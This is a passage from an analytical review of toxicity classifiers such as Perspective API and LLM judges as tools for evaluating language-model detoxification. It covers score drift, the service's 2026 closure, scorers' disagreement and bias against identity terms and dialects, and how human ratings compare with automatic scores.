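| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 32 → 27 |
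| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 14.1% | 31 → 34 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 30 → 32 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 14.0% | 26 → 31 |

The model text-curie-001 rose 12 places with a change of only 1.7 percentage points. HELM used five continuations per prompt, so if 22% of its prompts were toxic, as in the full dataset, that change is about 19 continuations out of 1,100. A dozen models lay within that range, and their order would have been fragile even without drift. The least toxic models hardly moved.

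In the fourth column, where the prompts were rescored as well as the continuations, every model has a higher toxic fraction than in the third. The continuations and their scores are the same in both columns; only the sorting of prompts into toxic and non-toxic changed. Suppose there are three equally large groups of prompts, whose continuations are toxic 2%, 8% and 20% of the time. If the old labels count the second and third groups as toxic, the toxic prompts average 14% and the non-toxic ones 2%. If the new labels count only the third group as toxic, the averages rise to 20% and 5%, although the model is the same. Most studies sort prompts by the labels published in 2020, so they report lower toxicity on both kinds of prompt than they would with up-to-date labels.

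### Reused baselines

Papers on detoxification often copy the published results of earlier methods instead of running the methods again. UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model's predictions while it writes, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months after a conference accepted the UDDIA paper, and the figure fell to 23.6%. A new method that scored 30% in 2023 would have seemed better than UDDIA, even though Perspective rated its text as more toxic than UDDIA's when both were scored at the same time.

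*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored old continuations before comparing them with those from its own method. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 Large without detoxification had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.39. DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic text, had 0.27. GeDi, which uses smaller models to guide the choice of each token, and UDDIA both had 0.24. Comparing UDDIA's published 0.332 with GeDi's rescored 0.24 would have made GeDi look clearly better, although the two tied when both were rescored.

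Rescoring also makes progress since GPT-2 look smaller. The base models that Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu tested in 2026 had toxicity probabilities of 20% to 22% on non-toxic prompts, less than half the smallest GPT-2's figure in 2020. But the rescored figure for GPT-2 Large in *Goodtriever* is 25%. The comparison is imperfect because the models and prompts differ, but much of the apparent improvement may come from classifier drift.

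Drift would leave the methods' ranking unchanged if it affected them all alike. To test whether it did, Pozzobon and colleagues took six sets of results, five from detoxification methods and one from plain GPT-2, and rescaled each date's scores so that the most toxic set had 1 and the least toxic had 0. This removes any shift or stretch common to all six. Most of the rescaled scores stayed the same, but UDDIA's rose and DAPT's fell. If the same two sets were the most and least toxic on both dates, their scores were fixed at 1 and 0, so two of the four scores that could change did. Perspective's updates evidently affected the scores of some methods more than others.

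### When drift matters to a filtering study

Let p be the true share of a model's continuations that are toxic. If a classifier flags a share TPR of toxic texts and a share FPR of harmless ones, the measured toxic fraction is

m = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

When a researcher scores models A and B with the same version, and the two rates are the same for both models' text, the measured difference is

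m(A) − m(B) = (TPR − FPR) · (p(A) − p(B))

A classifier update can change the size of the difference between two models' measured toxicity but can't reverse it, as long as the classifier flags toxic text more often than harmless text. Scoring everything on one day is then enough to show which model is more toxic. It isn't enough when the classifier's error rates depend on the kind of text and the two models write different kinds.

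Filtering is likely to create that situation. Suppose an unfiltered model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 40 are abusive and 60 are harmless but mention race or sex in words that an old version of Perspective flags by mistake. A developer uses that version to filter the training data, which removes documents of both kinds, and a model trained on the remaining data writes 30 abusive continuations and 10 of the harmless kind. With the old version, the number of flagged continuations falls from 100 to 40, or 60%. With a newer version that doesn't make the mistake, it falls from 40 to 30, or 25%. Each comparison uses one version throughout, yet the measured benefit of filtering is more than twice as large with the old version.

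The results of a filtering study can therefore depend on when the researchers filtered the training data, when the prompts were labelled, and when the researchers scored the output. The number of RTP sentences scoring at or above 0.5 halved between 2020 and 2023, so anyone repeating the study with the same threshold but a different version of the classifier could end up with a noticeably different training set.

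Drift is unlikely to explain why Longpre and colleagues' filtered models wrote less toxic text, as long as the researchers scored all their models at about the same time. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Drift in output scores can't have affected their recognition tests, which had their own labels. Small differences are more vulnerable to drift. Under strong steering, Li and colleagues' clean model scored about one point better on RTP than the model trained on 4chan posts, and another version of Perspective might well reverse their order.

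Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs along with the scores and the scoring date, and that they rescore earlier work before comparing new results with it. They advise leaderboards to keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the outputs of all earlier models need rescoring. Such a set can miss drift in kinds of text it doesn't contain, so it should include plenty of model-generated text.

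### The closure and the archive

All of this advice depends on access to the classifier, but Perspective API won't be running after 31 December 2026. According to the closing notice, Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It also stopped accepting access requests after February 2026, so researchers without an account could no longer use Perspective to rescore text even before the closure. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool as a reason, though Dan and colleagues still listed Perspective among the usual scorers in 2026.

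To preserve Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues sent it 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million texts, and most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. For each text they published the six main scores, the time of the request and an identifier. They didn't publish the texts, so users have to retrieve them from the original datasets, where some social media posts may no longer be available.

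The archive includes RTP's prompts and human-written continuations, so future studies can at least sort the prompts by labels from 2026. The archive also provides a third date for measuring drift. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, the public dataset from the 2023 rescoring, preserves material from RTP, HELM and UDDIA. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the archived texts to see how its scores relate to Perspective's.

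But researchers can't use the archive to score the new text that each new model generates. It also doesn't contain the continuations from the experiments of Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues, or Wang and colleagues, so it can't be used to tell how much those results depend on the version of Perspective. It doesn't include ToxiGen either, so anyone who wants Perspective's scores for ToxiGen's statements, and still has access, has until the end of December to get them.

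Perspective doesn't disclose a version number, so the time of each request is the only clue to which version produced a score. An update during those three months would leave scores from two versions mixed together in the archive. Two German-language datasets appear twice, because Hartmann and colleagues scored separate public copies of each. If the copies were scored on different days, comparing their scores may show whether Perspective changed in between.

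### Replacements with a fixed version

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to have a fixed version that a paper can cite. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, comes closest because anyone can store its weights and run them indefinitely. Its training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. That is a drawback for a new standard but useful for continuity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Detoxify because they could no longer access Perspective.

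Stored weights still don't guarantee a repeatable result. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors on the same machine-written texts. The test measured F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that are flagged. One Detoxify model's F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.802 and another's from 0.730 to 0.811. The original paper had not stated its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues chose new ones that maximized F1. They attribute the gains to updated models, but the new thresholds may account for some of the improvement.

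Perspective's F1 was almost unchanged in the same test, at 0.819 against 0.821. This is weak evidence that drift had stopped, because if an update had lowered every score by 0.1, lowering the threshold by the same amount would have kept F1 the same.

Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI's free moderation endpoint runs under the name omni-moderation-latest, behind which the model may change. This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which Becker and colleagues used. But OpenAI can withdraw fixed versions too. Its *Deprecations* page records that it gave six months' notice before shutting down text-moderation-007, the numbered version of its previous model, on 27 October 2025. *Optimus* (2025), a study of toxicity in fine-tuned chatbots, used OpenAI's old endpoint as a baseline. It reports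 an average F1 of 74.5% for that endpoint, 70% for Perspective and 90.3% for classifiers built from LLaMA-2-Chat. Researchers can no longer rerun the OpenAI baseline, and from January they won't be able to rerun Perspective either.

With open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the user supplies a written policy that defines what to flag, so changing the policy changes the classifier even if the weights stay fixed. *ModelCitizens* (2025) placed Llama Guard's own list of safety categories before a question about whether a statement was harmful in its context. For Perspective, it used a toxicity cut-off of 0.7, stricter than RTP's 0.5. To identify the version of a guard model it used, a paper therefore has to specify the policy and threshold as well as the weights.

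The same goes for general language models used as judges, many of which run only on their makers' servers. Their labels can also differ between runs. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments a second time, 2.4% of its labels changed. By comparison, Perspective's drift between 2020 and 2023 changed the labels of about 10% of RTP prompts.

### Agreement between the scorers

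A fixed version makes a result repeatable, but researchers who switch scorers also need to know how the new scores relate to the old ones. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same sentences, built by combining 125 groups with hateful phrases and calls to action. The average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797, and the averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's endpoint fell between those two.

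The different averages matter because no single formula can convert one scale into another, as one can with Celsius and Fahrenheit. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.417 and Perspective 0.508. For the same sentences about Christians, OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.814 and Perspective 0.588. A conversion fitted on one group would give wrong scores for the other. The comparison is slightly unfair to Perspective, which was scoring toxicity while the other systems were scoring hate.

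Similar overall accuracy can hide such disagreement. In tests by Becker and colleagues, Perspective, OpenAI's current endpoint and both Detoxify models had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.84. But Perspective's F1 was 0.933 on text written by GPT-3.5 and 0.593 on text written by OPT, an older open model. Their own judge, GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the human labels on 6% of the GPT-3.5 texts and 29% of the OPT texts, and its most common mistake was to label harmless text hateful. Ranking language models by toxicity assumes that the scorer makes about the same mistakes on each of them, which was not true of Perspective or GPT-5-mini in these tests.

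Yue and Vance traced one such mistake to a single word. Among news comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or related words and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. All seven language models they tested had the same bias. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose with every level of reply in Haiku's labels but fell slightly in the human labels.

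Instruction-tuned models also tend to address the reader, so this bias could distort a comparison with a base model. Suppose that 5% of each model's output is toxic and that the judge catches 80% of it. If the judge wrongly flags 12% of the base model's harmless text and 20% of the tuned model's, the measured toxic fractions are 15.4% and 23%. Tuning would appear to have made the model about 50% more toxic, even though it had changed only the form of address.

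Choosing the judge that agrees best with people doesn't reliably prevent this. When Yue and Vance had each model flag as many comments as the human raters did, Claude Haiku agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma 3 27B did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. But Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling.

Yue and Vance correct the model's estimate using human labels on a random sample, weighted towards the comments that matter most to the result. The corrected estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the model makes, and a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. The mathematics applies to any weighted sum of labels whose weights add up to zero. The difference between two language models' toxic fractions is such a sum, so the method should work for detoxification studies too, though they tested it only on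 conversations. A change in the scorer between two studies would then make the estimates less precise but not biased.

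## Matched-sentence and dialect tests: false positives on identity terms

Harmless words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black", can raise a toxicity score, just as "you" can. Researchers call these words identity terms. The simplest way to check for the error is a matched-sentence test, which replaces only the identity term in a sentence and compares the scores. If a classifier gives "I am a gay man" 0.6 and "I am a tall man" 0.1, the gap of 0.5 must come from the changed word.

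The test assumes that swapping the identity term leaves the sentence equally harmless. But "They are good with money" is a compliment when said of accountants and an old slur when said of Jewish people. Researchers therefore use short, plain sentences, which keep the comparison clean but are less like real text.

### How a classifier learns to flag a group's name

Jigsaw's researchers found the fault in early versions of their classifier. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced it to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The last column below is calculated from their figures with Bayes' rule, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set.

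| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

In this collection, more than half of the comments containing the word "gay" are toxic. A classifier produces a false positive when that association outweighs the rest of a plainly harmless sentence.

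As a remedy, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, enough to bring the toxic share for each term into line with that of the whole dataset. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages added instead, and trained each version ten times.

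For the test, they inserted 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They measured bias by summing |FPR − FPR(t)| over all terms t, where FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test and FPR(t) is the rate on sentences containing t. The sum was 74.13 for the original classifier, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the balanced one. Each term can add at most 1, so the sum shouldn't exceed 51, and the published figures are probably totals over the ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

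The remedy therefore removed a bit less than a third of the bias. On ordinary comments, the AUROC was 0.960 before the remedy and 0.959 after. Since this usual measure of a classifier's quality reflected neither the bias nor its reduction, we can infer little from a high AUROC for Perspective about how it treats identity terms.

### Reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the group and changes the rest of the sentence as little as possible, so that "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Interviews with staff at 16 organizations that work on online hate suggested further cases. Several interviewees worried about *counterspeech*, replies that quote or mention abuse to object to it. The set has 3,728 short sentences, and five annotators checked every label.

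The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020. They used its identity attack score, not its main toxicity score, and counted any text scoring above 50% as hateful.

| Kind of harmless sentence | Example | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | An exclamation about a bad day | 98.0% |
| Neutral statement about a group | "I live with two [group]." | 84.1% |
| Positive statement about a group | "I love [group]." | 54.0% |
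| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | A speaker's boast about themselves | 28.4% |
| Objection that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18.4% |
| Objection that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |

Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences, and its accuracy was 80% or 81% for each of the seven groups in the test. Most of its errors were on sentences that put a group's name near a hostile word, regardless of how the sentence used them. It flagged all 51 of the harmless sentences that used one of three particular slurs. Perspective was therefore close to measuring wording alone, though the swearing result shows that it did more than match a list of bad words.

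When a language model continues a hateful opening by objecting to it, this counterspeech may count as toxic, while a continuation that changes the subject passes. A detoxification benchmark scored this way probably rewards models for changing the subject rather than objecting, though the size of the effect could differ for the main toxicity score.

### A later audit of five services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues repeated the swaps on commercial services from Jigsaw, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google between March and August 2024. They built 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon, Li and colleagues and another 9,190 from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. In each pair, one sentence named a minority and the other the corresponding majority.

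Terms for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences. "Gay" had the largest effect, raising scores by an average of 0.24. A harmless sentence that scored 0.35 with "straight" would score 0.59 with "gay" and cross the usual threshold. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised scores by only 0.05, and terms for Latino people often lowered them slightly. The imbalance Jigsaw found in its Wikipedia comments also appears in HateXplain, a newer dataset in which annotators labelled 85% of the sentences containing the neutral minority terms as hate speech.

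Perspective seems to have improved on neutral statements. In the audit, it flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements. Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of the services' false positives by cause. Neutral sentences naming a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives and between 15% and 27% of those from each of the other services. Google's separate moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

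Perspective missed 75.4% of ToxiGen's hateful statements, so steering could have lowered Li and colleagues' ToxiGen scores without removing this kind of veiled hostility. On HateXplain, Perspective's false positive rate was 42.3%. That figure probably overstates its errors, because the words that contributed most included "loser" and "coward" as well as "gay", and an insult can be toxic without being hate speech.

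### African-American English

Researchers can also change a sentence's dialect while keeping its meaning. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The second sentence is an ordinary way of saying the first in African-American English.

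They then trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. One classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety the program associates with white Americans. The other wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive. The first classifier's overall accuracy was still higher for African-American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels.

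The labels themselves may be mistaken. The researchers asked new annotators whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For the tweets in African-American English, 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, many of the original labels seem to depend on what annotators knew about the speaker, and a classifier given isolated sentences also lacks this information.

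The evidence against Perspective is weaker than the paired sentences suggest. Its toxicity score correlated with African-American English at 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labelled collections, but at only 0.056 on random tweets. If few random tweets contain much dialect, the correlation could be that small even with a large error on those few, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

Detoxification can pass the problem on to language models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 Medium with several methods, using labelled data from Civil Comments. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including pairs with one version in each dialect and tweets that mentioned a minority.

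Detoxification with PPLM, which adjusts activations using a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority (increases of 0.74 and 1.46 in cross-entropy loss). GeDi, which uses a second, smaller model to guide the choice of tokens, widened the gap between dialects. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on the white-aligned versions before detoxification, and almost 400 times at the highest strength.

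Such a ratio comes from a model that detoxification has damaged too badly for anyone to deploy. But the pattern also appeared in human judgements. When annotators compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2, the detoxified models did worse on African-American English for relevance, fluency and style, and their continuations tended to change the subject.

All of these methods modify a finished model or its output, so the study doesn't show that filtering pretraining data has the same effect. It does show a gap in how researchers measure how much steering degrades a model. Li and colleagues reported the average loss on OpenWebText, which could hide a large rise on one dialect or on mentions of one group. Measuring the loss on paired tweets as well would reveal such a rise.

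### The same sentence in another language

Translation allows a matched test across languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, used Perspective to score German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their machine translations into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

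A translation program might have softened the insults, so the researchers also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher. German summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia articles also scored higher than their English counterparts, although an encyclopedia contains little abuse in either language.

Repeated scores also suggest a fault in the classifier. In a separate sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, ten values, each repeated to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of all scores. Other languages showed no such repetition, and the researchers found no word or special character that explained it.

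Classifiers can also score abusive text too low. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer who filtered a multilingual corpus at one threshold would therefore remove too much German and too little Hindi. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides test sentences, including counterspeech, in ten languages and doesn't depend on machine translation. It omits reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

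### How falling mentions can look like detoxification

Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data writes 1,000 continuations. The classifier wrongly flags 30 of the 100 that mention a group harmlessly, and correctly flags all 20 that are abusive. It makes the same mistakes on the training data, so filtering removes much of the text about these groups, and a model trained on the remaining text mentions them in only 20 continuations.

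| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless continuations that name a group | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged (30%) | 30 | 6 |
| Abusive continuations, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 26 |

The measured toxic fraction falls from 5% to 2.6% only because the model has stopped talking about certain people, while the amount of abuse it writes is unchanged.

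The assumption about training data is realistic. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods those reports describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data.

The 30% error rate is less certain, and the result depends heavily on it. If the classifier wrongly flagged 15.9% of the mentions, as Perspective's identity-attack score did with neutral statements in 2020, the flags would fall by 35%. If the rate were 1.2%, as the 2024 audit found on ToxiGen, the flags would fall by less than 5%. Real continuations include jokes, quotations and arguments as well as neutral statements, so the true rate for a given study could be anywhere in this range or above it.

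Longpre and colleagues' results offer a partial check on whether filtered models score as less toxic because they avoid mentioning identity groups. Every opening in their representational-bias test mentions a group, so a model couldn't avoid the subject entirely, yet the strictest filter still cut the toxic fraction by more than two-thirds. However, Perspective scored only the continuations, and a model can change the subject after the first few words.

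Steering studies have the same weakness. If a toxicity direction partly tracks mentions of Jewish people, as it may have in Li and colleagues' 25% model, steering away from it might lower the Perspective score partly by making the model mention them less often.

### The circularity argument

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object more generally that Perspective has been used to label toxicity datasets, filter the text used to train language models and grade the resulting models. When Perspective wrongly flags harmless text, the filter removes it from the training corpus, so the model can't learn from it, and the same error then lowers the model's toxicity score. Grading with Perspective therefore can't reveal the harmless text that the filter wrongly removed or the hateful text that it wrongly kept.

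If filtering with a classifier lowers a model's toxicity scores on that same classifier, this is not evidence that the classifier measures toxicity, because any classifier can produce this result. For example, if a classifier flagged every mention of cheese as toxic, filtering with it would produce a model that seldom wrote about cheese, and the classifier would then give that model much lower toxicity scores.

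The argument undermines the score as proof of success, but it doesn't show that filtering failed. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues' position paper doesn't estimate how much of any reported improvement comes from shared errors. Longpre and colleagues' word-list filter allows a rough estimate because it didn't use Perspective. It lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 10 percentage points, against 12 for the Perspective filter that removed a similar share of C4. Using Perspective for both filtering and scoring therefore added little on those prompts. It may have added more on toxic prompts, where the drops were 10 and 19 points respectively.

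The comparison can't settle the matter because a list of obscenities shares some of Perspective's errors; for instance, it removes reclaimed slurs. Shared errors also limit the obvious reply to the argument, which is to filter with one classifier and grade with another. In the example above, it doesn't matter which program did the filtering. If the new grader also wrongly flags 30% of harmless mentions, the flags still fall from 50 to 26. If it wrongly flags 5%, they fall from 25 to 21, which is much closer to the truth.

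A second classifier helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. In the 2024 audit, all five services scored LGBTQ terms too high, even though they came from four different companies. Detoxify would be a poor choice for checking Perspective because it was trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Detoxify's documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities.

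Retraining corrects some errors better than others. Adding harmless examples removed part of the bias in Jigsaw's early classifier, and Perspective's low error rate on ToxiGen's harmless statements suggests that later versions removed more. But the audit still found the bias on the word "gay", and a classifier can't learn from isolated sentences who is using a reclaimed slur. Updating the classifier also doesn't fix a model whose training data was filtered by an older version. Because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, researchers often can't tell which errors their filter made.

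Another response is to use metrics designed to reveal bias. Dixon, Li and colleagues use an invented classifier to show why ordinary AUROC isn't enough. The classifier gives every comment containing "short" a higher score than comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each group of comments, it ranks toxic above harmless well, with an AUROC of 0.93. When the groups are combined, the AUROC drops to 0.79, because harmless comments about short people outscore toxic comments about others. Their *pinned AUROC* tests each group's comments mixed with an equal number from the whole collection, and it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. Borkan and colleagues later developed a fuller set of such measures, which also need no threshold.

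These metrics can help a researcher choose a grader, but they don't correct a toxic fraction that a biased grader has already produced. It would help more to report, beside the total, separate rates for continuations that name a group and those that don't. In the worked example, the classifier flags 30% of the continuations that name a group, both before and after filtering. It flags 2.2% of the rest before filtering and 2.0% after. These rates would show that the improvement came from fewer mentions of groups.

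Researchers could also run a matched-sentence test on the output by replacing the group's name in each flagged continuation and scoring it again. A continuation that passes after the swap is probably a false positive, but a human reader has to check, because changing the target can also turn a real slur into a harmless remark.

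## Human ratings compared with automatic scores

Only human readers can judge whether a classifier is right about the text that language models write. When Gehman and colleagues released RTP, three of them did a small check of this kind on 100 OpenWebText documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. Their judgements agreed with Perspective for 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlations with its scores were 0.83 and 0.65 respectively.

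With samples of 100, the gap between 88% and 80% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the correlations is less likely to be, at nearly three times its standard error. Perspective probably tracked human judgement less closely on machine-written text, which differs from the comments Jigsaw trained it on. But the check covered only an unmodified model, and a classifier that works well on ordinary output may do worse on detoxified output.

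### Human ratings of filtered models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained three more on filtered versions of C4, which excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively on Perspective. In the table, the toxicity probabilities were measured using RTP prompts. The loss columns cover C4 documents scoring below 0.1 and those scoring 0.5 or more. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word from a long passage.

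| Documents removed | Share kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

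Welbl and colleagues probably started from a different version of C4 than Longpre and colleagues did, which would explain why these thresholds look much stricter than Longpre and colleagues' thresholds. A word list had already removed many obscene documents from the version Welbl and colleagues used, and only 0.6% of the rest scored 0.5 or more. Longpre and colleagues' unfiltered version apparently still contained such documents, because their own word filter removed 21% of it, and 24% scored above 0.5.

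The mildest filter raised the loss on toxic text by 0.54 and hardly changed it on harmless text. The strictest raised the loss by 0.90 on toxic text and 0.17 on harmless text, and the resulting model predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Toxicity was also slightly harder to detect from this model's activations, with the F1 of a linear probe trained for use with PPLM falling from 0.78 to 0.73. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, and the study has no control model trained on a random 22%, so some of the damage may come from less varied training text.

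The researchers also tested PPLM and a test-time filter. The test-time filter generates up to four continuations and keeps the first that a separate classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. Combining it with the strictest training filter reduced the toxicity probability to 0.08 on toxic prompts and 0.01 on non-toxic ones.

Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 texts per setting. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 rated each text. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and stopped at the end of a sentence. High-scoring texts were rare after detoxification, so the researchers oversampled them and weighted the ratings to compensate.

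Annotators read the prompt but rated only what the continuation added to it. In one example from their instructions, the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live" and the continuation is "in nice houses", which counts as toxic because it extends the insult. Perspective scored only the continuation, so it could not detect this kind of toxicity.

Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together and ranked the methods in nearly the same order. This partly answers the circularity objection, because annotators who had no part in the filtering also rated the text less toxic. However, their guidelines were adapted from Perspective's, so their ratings support filtering only as a way to reduce toxicity as Jigsaw defines it. The annotators also rated the detoxified models' text almost as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the original model's, despite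 the detoxified models' higher losses.

Agreement about individual texts was weaker. The rank correlation between Perspective and the annotators was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 for the most filtered one, and 0.17 when the researchers added the test-time filter. Adding PPLM as well raised it back to 0.49, so stronger detoxification doesn't always reduce the correlation. The researchers had trained the test-time filter's classifier on Civil Comments, and it matched the annotators better than Perspective did in seven of eight settings.

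The correlation between human ratings and automatic scores also depended on length. It was low for the unfiltered model's continuations of toxic prompts when they were under 50 words. Most RealToxicityPrompts studies score only 20 tokens, or about 15 words.

### The growing share of false alarms

After strong detoxification, the annotators judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. These included a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness", which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95. The evidence is thinnest for the strongest intervention, which combined all three methods and left only three texts in the highest score band.

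After detoxification, most of a classifier's flags can be false alarms even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic texts and the classifier flags them all, along with 20 harmless ones. False alarms make up 20 of the 120 flags, or 17%. Detoxification then reduces the toxic texts to 5, all of which the classifier flags. If the model's harmless writing stays the same, the classifier still flags 20 harmless texts, so false alarms make up 20 of the 25 flags, or 80%.

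In this example the score understates the improvement, since flags fall by 79% while toxic texts fall by 95%. But further improvement in the score may mean very little. Another method could reduce the flags from 25 to 10 by avoiding 15 of the harmless texts, while the model still writes the same 5 toxic ones.

Identity terms, which classifiers learn to associate with abuse, accounted for many of the remaining flags. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the unfiltered model to 30.2% for the most filtered model. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

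The share containing "gay" would rise by this much if filtering cut the total number of flagged continuations by 86% and left the number containing the word unchanged, so the increase doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote it more often. Some of these flags were also correct. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

### Prompts in two dialects

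Welbl and colleagues had the models continue tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English. For the unfiltered model, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 0.72 on the African-American English set and 0.59 on the white-aligned set. The average human ratings were almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.10. For the most filtered model, Perspective's figures were 0.22 and 0.14, and the human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04.

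The researchers see the contrast as a sign that automatic evaluation has limits, but the human sample was too small to support much of a conclusion. If every continuation of a given dialect had the same chance of being toxic, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that 5.0% and 3.5% of continuations were toxic. The human ratings covered 100 texts per dialect for each model, and their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the difference between dialects. The ratings are therefore compatible with both no gap and the 1.5-point gap that Perspective's figures suggest.

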